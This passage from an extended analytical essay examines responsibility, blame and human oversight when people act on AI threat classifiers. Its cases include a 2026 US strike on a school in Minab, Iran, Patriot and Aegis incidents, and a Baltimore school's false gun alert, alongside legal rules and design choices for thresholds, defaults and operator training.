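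Justifying the decision to fire requires reasons of the kind Zerilli and colleagues describe, which set out what the officer knew, what the rules required and why the evidence was strong enough. A perfect trace of the classifier would not supply them, because it would show how the score reached 0.91 but not that 0.91 was enough to justify killing two people. A good reason need not be a complete account of what went on in the officer's head. If the boat really had ignored two warnings, that could justify firing even if a hunch had first drawn the officer's attention to it. But the officer must have had the reason when they fired, so an officer who fired because the symbol was red cannot use a tarpaulin they first noticed on the recording as a justification.

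## Who answers for the decision

An officer who can justify firing may still have to answer for the deaths, and so may people who were not at the console. Those who call for accountability after a wrongful strike may want an account of what happened and why, a judgment about who deserves moral blame, legal liability, or repair. Legal liability means that a court or disciplinary board can penalise someone or order them to pay. Repair could include an apology, money for the families, or a correction to whatever went wrong.

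A government can explain a mistaken strike, discipline staff and compensate victims without accepting legal liability or prosecuting anyone. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* cites this strike as an example of reliance on an outdated map. The United States gave China a detailed explanation, which China rejected. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, but nobody stood trial. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, but called the payment voluntary and admitted no legal liability.

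### Why nobody can punish an algorithm

If a classifier mislabels an airliner, engineers can retrain it, raise its threshold or withdraw it. They can't punish it, because punishment condemns someone who can understand the condemnation and takes away something they value. A classifier has no career, money or freedom to lose. Deleting it only prevents further mistakes, as scrapping a faulty radar does.

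Several people and organisations remain, and each controlled something different:

| Who | What they controlled | What they might have to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to check, follow or override the flag in the time available | Skipping a useful check or ignoring contrary evidence |
| Commander | The threshold, the operating mode and the pace of work | Accepting too many errors or leaving no time for checks |
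| Developer | The training data, the tests and the display | Concealing a known fault or using careless criteria for a label |
| Procurer | Which system the armed forces bought, and for what use | Approving it for conditions in which nobody had tested it |
| State | The armed forces as a whole, their budget and their courts | Compensating victims, investigating and prosecuting |

In practice, courts may not be able to hold some of the parties involved liable. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and the companies that built the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes, which shot the plane down. In 1992 an American appeals court dismissed all the claims because US law bars such suits over combat operations. In 1996 the government agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

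### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. People normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible because that person can predict and control it. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own rules, so neither may be able to predict its behaviour. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them for something they could not control, and the machine cannot take the blame instead.

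In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could choose a wrong target, the commander did not choose the target, and the weapon cannot be punished. Sparrow concludes that none of them can fairly be held responsible, so using such weapons would be wrong.

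A threat flag leaves a smaller responsibility gap than a fully autonomous weapon does, because a person decides whether to act on it. Military classifiers also fit Matthias's description imperfectly, because they usually cannot change after approval. But a gap remains. If a crew has no time for any check, follows a flag that is 92 per cent likely to be right, and kills the people on an airliner, the crew may have done nothing wrong.

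One reply is that people can foresee how often a machine will err even if they cannot foresee each error. In the earlier raid of 10,000 tracks, a crew that obeys every flag fires on 160 airliners. A commander who has seen the test results and orders crews to obey every flag knows roughly how many airliners they will fire on. The commander therefore has to explain why that many deaths were acceptable, and deserves blame if they were not. This seems the strongest of the replies, but it works only if someone has measured the error rate in similar conditions. If nobody has, the commander can still be held responsible for using an untested system.

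In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that a high-ranking person agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. That person could give an account and arrange compensation, and would have a good reason to demand thorough testing. Moral blame is harder to transfer, because someone who volunteers to take the blame for a mistake they could not have prevented is still not guilty of it.

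Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reject Sparrow's premise in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They argue that the fair distribution of risk matters most, and that governments must regulate a weapon's design and manufacture accordingly. On this view, an accidental death for which nobody is to blame can be tolerable. Such a death is easier to accept if the weapon lowers the danger to civilians than if it lowers only the danger to the soldiers using it.

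A responsibility gap can also open without a learning machine. If ten people handle a target file and any of them could have caught the error, each can blame the other nine. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

### The operator as crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, is more concerned that the wrong person will be blamed for a failure than that nobody will. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the system and of the organisation behind it.

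One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it, so the operators thought it was closed. Calling this operator error is accurate but incomplete, and it draws attention away from whoever designed the light.

Blame is harder to assign in the later case of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber and charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, so she clearly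 bore some blame. But Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that people are known to do badly.

A rule that an operator must approve every flag can make the operator answerable for decisions they had no time to check. If 50 flags arrive in an hour, the operator has an average of 72 seconds for each. If a useful check takes five minutes, they can check at most 12 of the 50, but every approval will carry their name. Much of the blame then belongs to whoever set the pace, as with the reported 20-second approvals of Lavender's names.

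### How people assign blame

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how potential jurors would judge a doctor who rejects an AI's advice. They had 2,000 American adults read about a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard treatment, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When the AI had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not protect the doctor in the same way.

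A study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested a case closer to a missed threat. Mock jurors read about a radiologist who had failed to notice a brain bleed. The radiologist's mistake was the same in each version, but about 73 per cent of jurors sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50 per cent if the AI had missed it too. For a missed lung cancer, the shares were about 79 and 64 per cent.

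Experiments about public officials give less support to the idea that overriding a machine attracts blame. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy (2024) described judges who agreed or disagreed with an algorithm's advice. They found no general tendency to blame judges more for rejecting the advice or less for following it. Blame also did not differ significantly when the advice came from an algorithm rather than another source.

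In a military setting, people may care more about whether someone followed the chain of command. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people to judge a drone pilot who could strike a terrorist compound at the risk of killing a child. Participants blamed a human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it. The researchers suggest that people saw the pilot who launched as backed by superiors. If commanders have endorsed a targeting system, an operator who follows its flag may likewise be blamed less than one who overrides it.

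These studies measured the opinions of ordinary people reading short stories. An officer worries more about a promotion board or a court-martial, which may be harsher or more forgiving than the public. After the Patriot shootdowns, for example, US Central Command disciplined nobody.

### When following the machine is safer for a career

Expected blame can make an operator follow a flag that they should reject. Take the flagged track that gives a plausible radio answer and is 54 per cent likely to be an attacker. If a wrongful engagement is three times as bad as a miss, the operator should hold fire. But suppose that the operator expects 1 unit of blame for wrongly following the system and 5 for wrongly overriding it. The expected blame is then:

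- following the flag: 0.46 × 1 = 0.46
- overriding it: 0.54 × 5 = 2.7

An operator who only wants to avoid blame would fire. That operator would follow any flag with more than a 17 per cent chance of being right (1 ÷ (1 + 5)), although the losses justify firing only above 75 per cent.

Blame can also make the operator too reluctant to engage. An operator who expects 19 times as much blame for killing civilians as for letting an attack through would need to be 95 per cent sure before engaging, and so would refuse an ordinary flag in the raid, which is 92 per cent likely to be right. To make the operator's interests match the losses in this example, the organisation would have to blame the operator three times as heavily for a wrongful engagement as for a miss, whether or not the operator had followed the machine.

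What an organisation holds people accountable for also affects how carefully they check. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick returned to the flight simulator in which students had followed many wrong prompts, and told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong prompts.

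That result seems to conflict with the earlier experiment in which accountability had no significant effect on professional pilots. Pilots may already feel accountable whenever they fly, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. The wording of the instruction may also matter. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review of this research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that people think more carefully when they know before deciding that they will have to explain their reasoning to someone whose views they do not know. An operator who has to explain each refusal to a commander, and knows that the commander wants more strikes, may simply refuse less often.

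### What the law of war requires

The law of war imposes duties on people and states, whatever software they use. The most relevant is the duty to take feasible precautions, set out in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security describes the duty as binding customary law.

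Which precautions are feasible depends on the time and resources available. A Patriot crew with ten seconds may have done everything feasible after one electronic query. Planners who have had a building on file for years can be expected to look at a recent photograph. Commanders also have to take precautions when they set the pace, so they cannot escape the duty by hurrying the operator. If doubt remains about whether a school or another normally civilian building has a military use, attackers must presume that it does not.

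Command responsibility makes a military commander criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Just Security gives a stricter test, under which the commander must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, applies the stricter test to civilian superiors. Under either test, a subordinate must have committed a crime, and an honest mistake about a target may not be one. Commanders also answer for their own orders under the ordinary rules.

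A state can be legally responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which the United States ratified, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The law therefore leaves no responsibility gap at the level of the state, but finding a court that can hear a claim is difficult because states usually cannot be sued without their consent.

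### The school in Minab

The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, involved most of these people and duties. It was a planned attack on a fixed building, so the staff who prepared it did not face the time pressure of an incoming missile.

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none of them older than 13. Iranian state media first reported 168 deaths, and many outlets repeated that figure, but the local prosecutor lowered the total to 156 in April. The school had begun sending children home because of the war, but many parents had not yet arrived.

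The public evidence of American responsibility is strong. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk striking the naval base beside the school that day, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. Satellite images show that a wall had separated the school from the base for about a decade. Some details, including the number of munitions, are still uncertain, according to a reconstruction AP (2026) published in July.

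The US government said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base but had not formally accepted responsibility by late September. President Trump first blamed Iran. In June he said, "I don't think it was us."

#### How a school became a target

Anonymous officials are the main source for what happened inside the US military. According to reports that Just Security summarises, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the main target database, still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command used that entry to create coordinates for the strike without checking it against recent images.

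The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst recorded the change in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the people choosing targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office had warned about problems with the system in 2020.

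Commanders may have had a more general warning. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Zachary Cohen reports for CNN that databases contained warnings that information about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. His sources say senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", to supply enough targets for the start of the war.

The two reports are compatible, but they imply different kinds of fault. If only the analyst's note existed, the commanders did not know the building had changed and had no easy way to find out. If Cohen's sources are right, the commanders still did not know about the school, but they knew their information was too old to rely on. Going ahead anyway would be much harder to excuse, particularly since they could have struck the building a day later.

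They may also have skipped an available check. The Decoder reports that American doctrine includes an optional vetting step to test the intelligence behind a target. One former official found it unthinkable that a commander would omit this step before the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone requested the vetting.

#### What Maven did

Early accounts blamed people, not AI. The New York Times's sources described a common kind of human error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the compound was a deliberate target that staff would have chosen in advance from a list compiled over decades. AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI might even have prevented the strike, because software can compare old and new satellite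 images or search the internet for a school at the address.

Later reporting attributes a larger role to Maven. In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to summaries in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) and Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), the review attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, old satellite images and too much reliance on AI. Erfan also mentions staffing cuts. His headline overstates AI's role, because AI was only one of several causes and the Pentagon has published no such finding. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

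Both accounts could be true if Maven recommended the building because people had left the wrong label in the database. Just Security raises this possibility and suggests that the software may have made an old mistake look like a confident analysis. Without the records of what Maven displayed and what the officers did next, nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether this happened.

David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is probably true, but it does little to establish who is responsible, since a person can make the final decision without a real chance to notice the error.

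#### An inquiry without a published result

The military opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to an official quoted by Michigan Public (2026). An officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted findings in April. On 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Its findings were still unpublished in late October.

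Cohen's sources say that commanders also never asked the DIA for the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a major strike. A US official disputed the implication, saying that the investigation was meant to replace that review and took longer because the failures went back years and involved many layers. That could well explain the delay, but waiting also keeps the findings from other officers, who could use them to avoid repeating the mistake while the strikes continue.

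#### Was it a crime?

Lawyers mostly agree that the strike probably broke the law of war, but disagree about whether it was a war crime. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile relying on a decade-old label for a fixed building with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) also considers a breach of the duty of precaution likely, assuming officers relied on flawed AI outputs. It treats the spread of responsibility across many people as a danger in itself.

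A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind. Just Security argues that the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so an honest mistake does not qualify even if it was grossly negligent. But in September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and concluded that the United States had acted recklessly, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026).

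AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also found the school building was the missiles' intended point of impact. This does not mean that anyone knew there were children inside.

Much of the dispute is over whether recklessness is enough to make someone guilty of a war crime. Some international tribunals have accepted it for attacks on civilians, while the Rome Statute's general rule is stricter. According to an analysis on the legal website Lawfare, individuals may be guilty if they acted recklessly enough. On that view, the reported database warnings matter a great deal, because recklessness usually means knowing about a risk and taking it anyway.

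Even lawyers critical of the United States have faulted the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's analysis while accepting that American forces committed war crimes elsewhere in the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. The White House and State Department dismissed the report, which the mission had to write without an American response to its questions.

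A trial looks unlikely. The University of Waikato's *A war without accountability* explains that the International Criminal Court has no automatic jurisdiction because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. An American court-martial for dereliction of duty is more realistic, according to Just Security. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school, only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. They would still have to tie the failure to a particular person. If the fault lay in two databases that nobody had connected, the most likely defendant would be the officer who used the last wrong entry, the outcome Elish warns about.

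### Judging a decision after the outcome is known

Anyone reviewing the Minab strike already knows that the building was a school, which may make the warning signs look more obvious than they were at the time. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff told people about a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those he also told about a particular outcome rated it more likely than people who weren't told, even when he asked them to ignore what he had said about it.

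Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski showed that hindsight bias can affect a finding of negligence. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), they asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 per cent said yes. Others were given the same information about the risk, but also learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed. Of these, 57 per cent found the city negligent. Warning people about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

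Courts have long tried to allow for the limits of what a commander could know when making a decision. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered his troops to destroy much of northern Norway because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948. It found that his decision might have been wrong but judged him on the situation as it appeared to him at the time. The rule protects an honest and reasonable mistake, but not someone who could easily have learned the truth and did not look.

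A reviewer needs to separate what the decision-maker knew, what they could have found out in the time available, and what emerged only later. If a crew shot down an airliner when they still had 30 seconds to decide and a flight schedule within reach, the reviewer can fault them for not checking the schedule. The reviewer should use recordings of the screen, not the crew's memories, to make these distinctions.

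The answer can differ for each person involved. An officer at Central Command whose system had no access to the analyst's 2019 note could not have read it, but could still have looked at a recent satellite image, which would have shown a separate entrance and a playground. The managers responsible for those systems could have known that notes were getting lost, especially after the warning in 2020.

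A reviewer who already knows that a base has become a school or clinic is a poor judge of how easily an analyst would have spotted the change. A better test would give analysts 100 old target entries with current images, including a few such bases, without telling them the purpose. If nearly all of the analysts find those bases within minutes, the officers who did not look have little excuse. If most analysts miss them, more of the fault lies with the people who designed the review.

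The reviewer should apply the same standard to strikes that went well. A targeting officer who used an equally old entry without checking it, and hit a building that was still a barracks, took the same risk as the officers who targeted the school.

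## What to arrange beforehand and how to tell whether it works

Before an officer at Central Command used the outdated entry for the school in Minab, other people had left the analyst's tool unconnected to the target database and made target vetting optional. An air-defence crew or a school guard also has to work with similar choices made by others. Commanders, designers and regulators usually have weeks or months to make these choices, so they can do the calculations that an operator has no time for.

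### Who sets the threshold, and for which losses

An engineer can measure how many threats and how many harmless objects a classifier flags at each threshold. Choosing a threshold also requires judging how bad it is to miss a threat and how bad it is to flag a harmless object, so the choice should belong to someone accountable for both errors, usually a commander or a public official. That person should write down the losses they assumed for each error so that others can dispute them.

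Operators often use the same flag to decide where to look and when to act, though looking requires far less evidence. In the raid from the earlier examples, airliners outnumber attackers four to one and a wrongful engagement is three times as bad as a miss. Firing is justified only if the evidence is at least 12 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an airliner (3 × 4). If a needless look is a twentieth as bad as a miss, and looking reliably identifies the aircraft, looking is worthwhile even when the evidence is a fifth as likely to come from an attacker as from an airliner (0.05 × 4).

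Designers can allow for this with two symbols, one for tracks above the high threshold and one for tracks between the low and high thresholds. Out of 1,000 tracks in the raid, the low threshold from the earlier table flags 266 and the high one flags 147. The 147 are nearly all attackers. About 44 per cent of the other 119 are attackers, and the crew's checks would help most there. With a single symbol at the middle threshold, the crew would see 206 identical flags and could not tell which ones most needed checking.

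The people who choose the threshold may not bear the losses. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the programme's integration lead found "more of a free-for-all" in Somalia, where US forces tried out Maven early, than in better-known wars. Manson writes that the operational risks of getting things wrong were lower there, which may have been true for the programme but was not true for a herdsman whom the software took for a fighter.

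School officials have the opposite incentive, since missing a gun could lead to a massacre, while students bear most of the harm from a false alarm. But even a detector that raises many false alarms can miss a gun, because no threshold can help if the cameras never get a clear view of it. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) describes a shooting in January 2025 at Antioch High School in Nashville, where an AI gun detector was running but gave no alert before the gunfire. One student died, and a survivor has sued.

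### What the machine may decide alone

A commander has a good case for letting a machine act alone when waiting for a person to check its decision would do more harm than the check is likely to prevent. A gun that shoots down mortar rounds meets this condition. The commander also needs evidence that the machine's flags are reliable enough in similar conditions. Patriot's anti-radiation missile label was not reliable enough in 2003, even if a real missile would have left very little time to check.

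It is safer to delegate by type of target, area and time than to hand over a whole system. The Navy's Aegis makes this easier because it divides identification into automatic rules that crews can switch on separately, as Kahn and colleagues describe. One rule sends electronic queries to aircraft within a chosen area, another assigns identities, and a third removes likely clutter from the screen. If the third rule removes a real attacker from the display, no operator will have a chance to override that decision.

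Permission to engage automatically should also expire at a set time. Automatic engagement that is sensible during a raid, when 1 in 5 tracks is hostile, becomes reckless an hour later if the raid has ended and only 1 in 1,000 is. An expiry time means someone has to decide to renew the permission, whereas otherwise the system stays in automatic mode until somebody remembers to change it.

Requiring a person's approval doesn't guarantee that the person decides anything. In some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who concluded that such a system, when operated by poorly trained staff, is "de facto a fully automated system".

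### The default, and who may hold fire

Designers have to decide what the system does if the operator doesn't answer. In the raid, a flagged track is 92 per cent likely to be hostile, so the expected loss is 0.23 from firing and 0.92 from holding fire. On the quiet day, a flagged track is 4.5 per cent likely to be hostile, so the expected loss is about 2.9 from firing and 0.045 from holding fire. Firing is therefore the better default in the raid, but holding fire is much better on the quiet day.

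A system could switch defaults as conditions change, but each extra mode gives an operator one more thing to forget under stress. If Hawley is right, a forgotten mode contributed to the death of the F/A-18 pilot. Two modes are probably enough for most batteries. The screen should always show which one is active, and someone should repeat each change aloud.

An enemy may also jam the operator's link to the weapon. If the weapon then holds fire, an attack may get through, but if it fires, no one can stop a mistake. ARI calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, but notes that the risk of unintended engagements is also highest then. A battery defending a town from missiles may have to keep firing, while a drone sent to attack a building can usually turn back.

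Commanders should also decide who may delay firing. On the Vincennes, an officer warned that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain only raised a hand. A firmer rule would let anyone with certain kinds of evidence, such as a plausible radio answer, delay firing for perhaps ten seconds unless the commander explicitly overruled them.

This authority means little if people are punished for using it. An organisation should not punish a hold that the evidence supported, even if the track turns out to be hostile. In a partial precedent from American aviation, pilots who promptly report their inadvertent violations to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. Armed forces could similarly protect people who report a doubtful engagement, though they would still have to investigate recklessness.

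### Whether a second reader is independent

Suppose two analysts each catch 75 of every 100 wrong flags. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only about 6 of the 100. But suppose 20 of the wrong flags come from a database error that neither analyst can see. Each must then catch 75 of the other 80, and together they miss almost none of those. They still miss all 20 caused by the database error, so the second analyst cuts the number of wrong flags missed from 25 to about 20, when the commander may have expected 6.

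Two people can also miss the same problem even when they use different databases. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone in a flight simulator. Crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events the automation had not announced, and to follow its directions when other instruments contradicted them. Both crew members relied on the same automation, and each could assume the other was checking.

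A useful second reader therefore needs a different source, such as a new photograph when the first reader used a database. The second reader should also judge the target before seeing the first reader's answer or the machine's score. This is easy to arrange for a building that has been on file for years, because another analyst can look at a recent image the day before the strike. A crew with ten seconds will rarely have time for a second reader.

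### How a cancelled flag reaches everyone

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Software called Omnilert, which searches camera feeds for guns, flagged him as possibly armed. The following timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

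| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police liaison reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived |

According to the students' lawsuit, eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched all four. They found no weapon. One officer thanked the boys for not running away, which "would have been a real problem" (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*).

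The reviewers had caught the mistake within about two minutes, but the alert had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police, according to The Baltimore Banner's report on an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. The principal opened the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the message cancelling the alert. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, then contacted the police, and noticed the cancellation only after officers had cleared the grounds.

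The school system's procedure allowed only trained safety staff to validate or cancel an alert. Other staff received alerts "for awareness", a distinction that is hard for a principal to follow when they think there is a gunman outside. According to Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*, the lawsuit alleges that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That seems too strong, because there was a protocol and the review worked. But the officials had not made sure that everyone who received the alert would also learn the result of the review.

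A cancellation can greatly reduce the chance that an alert shows a real gun. Fewer than 1 per cent of the district's alerts required police. Suppose that 10 alerts in 1,000 show a real gun, and that reviewers cancel 98 per cent of the false alerts but only 1 per cent of the real ones. An alert still active after review then has about a 33 per cent chance of showing a real gun, while a cancelled alert has a chance of about 1 in 10,000. The principal mistook a cancelled alert for an active one.

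The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. The app should also mark the image as cancelled, so that the cancellation stays visible when someone enlarges it. Because an app cannot correct what one person has told another by phone, the police dispatcher should check the alert's current status before sending officers. At 7:17 the alert had been cancelled for 11 minutes, and a dispatcher with access to the system could have learned this in seconds.

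The district could also send alerts to principals only after the review. That would have prevented this mistake, but it would delay the response by a minute or two if the gun were real. A reasonable compromise is to let an unreviewed alert trigger steps that are easy to undo, such as locking the doors, and to wait for the review before sending armed police.

The vendor's staff are supposed to catch false alarms even earlier, by reviewing alerts that meet a set threshold before passing them to the school (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). If they reviewed the alert that evening, the first human reviewer let the error through and the second caught it. It is also unclear what the software mistook for a gun. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand.

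### Training people on the machine's mistakes

Training can make operators check an aid's advice more, but it seems to prepare them mainly for the kinds of mistake they have practised handling. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control plant with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen the mistakes checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. In the test, the people who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least.

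In *Experience of automation failures in training* (2016), Jürgen Sauer, Alain Chavaillaz and David Wastell trained 45 people with an aid that either was fully reliable, sometimes misdiagnosed faults, or sometimes missed them. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very likely to follow its wrong diagnoses. An air-defence crew that has practised only with a system that misses attackers may likewise be unprepared for a false missile symbol.

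In their study of crews, Skitka and colleagues also found that training people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong directions they followed, but not the number of events they missed when the automation did not alert them. Learning to question flags doesn't help an operator notice a threat that was never flagged, so crews probably also need a routine for scanning unflagged tracks.

Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin (2022) tested short tutorials for people using a machine-learning model. An interactive tutorial about the particular model reduced overreliance among people who were already good at the task, but not among people who were bad at it. This fits the evidence on explanations and suggests teaching operators to identify aircraft or vehicles unaided before teaching them when to doubt the machine.

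Operators rarely see a very good system fail. If 1 flag in 1,000 is wrong and a crew handles 20 a shift, it will see a wrong one about every 50 shifts. Airport security, where threats are also rare, has partly solved this problem. Some machines insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, which gives screeners practice and shows supervisors what the screeners miss. An air-defence unit could insert recorded false flags in the same way, but only while its launchers cannot fire.

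Training also becomes outdated when the software changes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add warnings meant to keep drivers attentive. The fix was a software update that came with optional notes and no training, and US regulators opened an investigation into it a few months later. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, with requalification when a system changes. A commander should at least tell crews when a new version changes the threshold for flagging a threat, because the same symbol will then be stronger or weaker evidence.

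### What the rules require

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing, trained operators and displays they can readily understand. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt. The directive does not set a minimum time for a decision.

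It clearly applies to a missile battery, but less clearly to software like Maven that recommends targets for other weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Meanwhile, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that President Trump directed the armed forces in June 2026 to adopt AI faster.

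The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but it is not legally binding and has no test for whether the training works.

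Talks at the United Nations concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Drafts the chair circulated in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In November 2026 states were deciding whether to begin negotiating a treaty. A treaty would probably not cover systems such as Maven, because the UN definition requires one system to both select and strike the target, according to Bot Mutiny's account of The Intercept's reporting.

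Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. If software identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to delay some of them until as late as December 2027.

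The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its list of high-risk uses also does not obviously include school cameras that look for guns without identifying people. So a targeting officer using Maven and a principal reading a gun alert could both fall outside the Act's most detailed rules on human oversight.

Besides its five-second minimum for lethal decisions, ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a standard document listing its tests, training data, known failures and appropriate uses. ARI argues that the conditions for overseeing a system are largely fixed once it is in service. That seems right for the training data and the display, but a commander can still change the threshold, the mode and the pace of work.

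### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, compared the requirements of 41 policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can then do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, since officials can point to the person who is supposed to catch its errors. Officials can also blame that person when something goes wrong.

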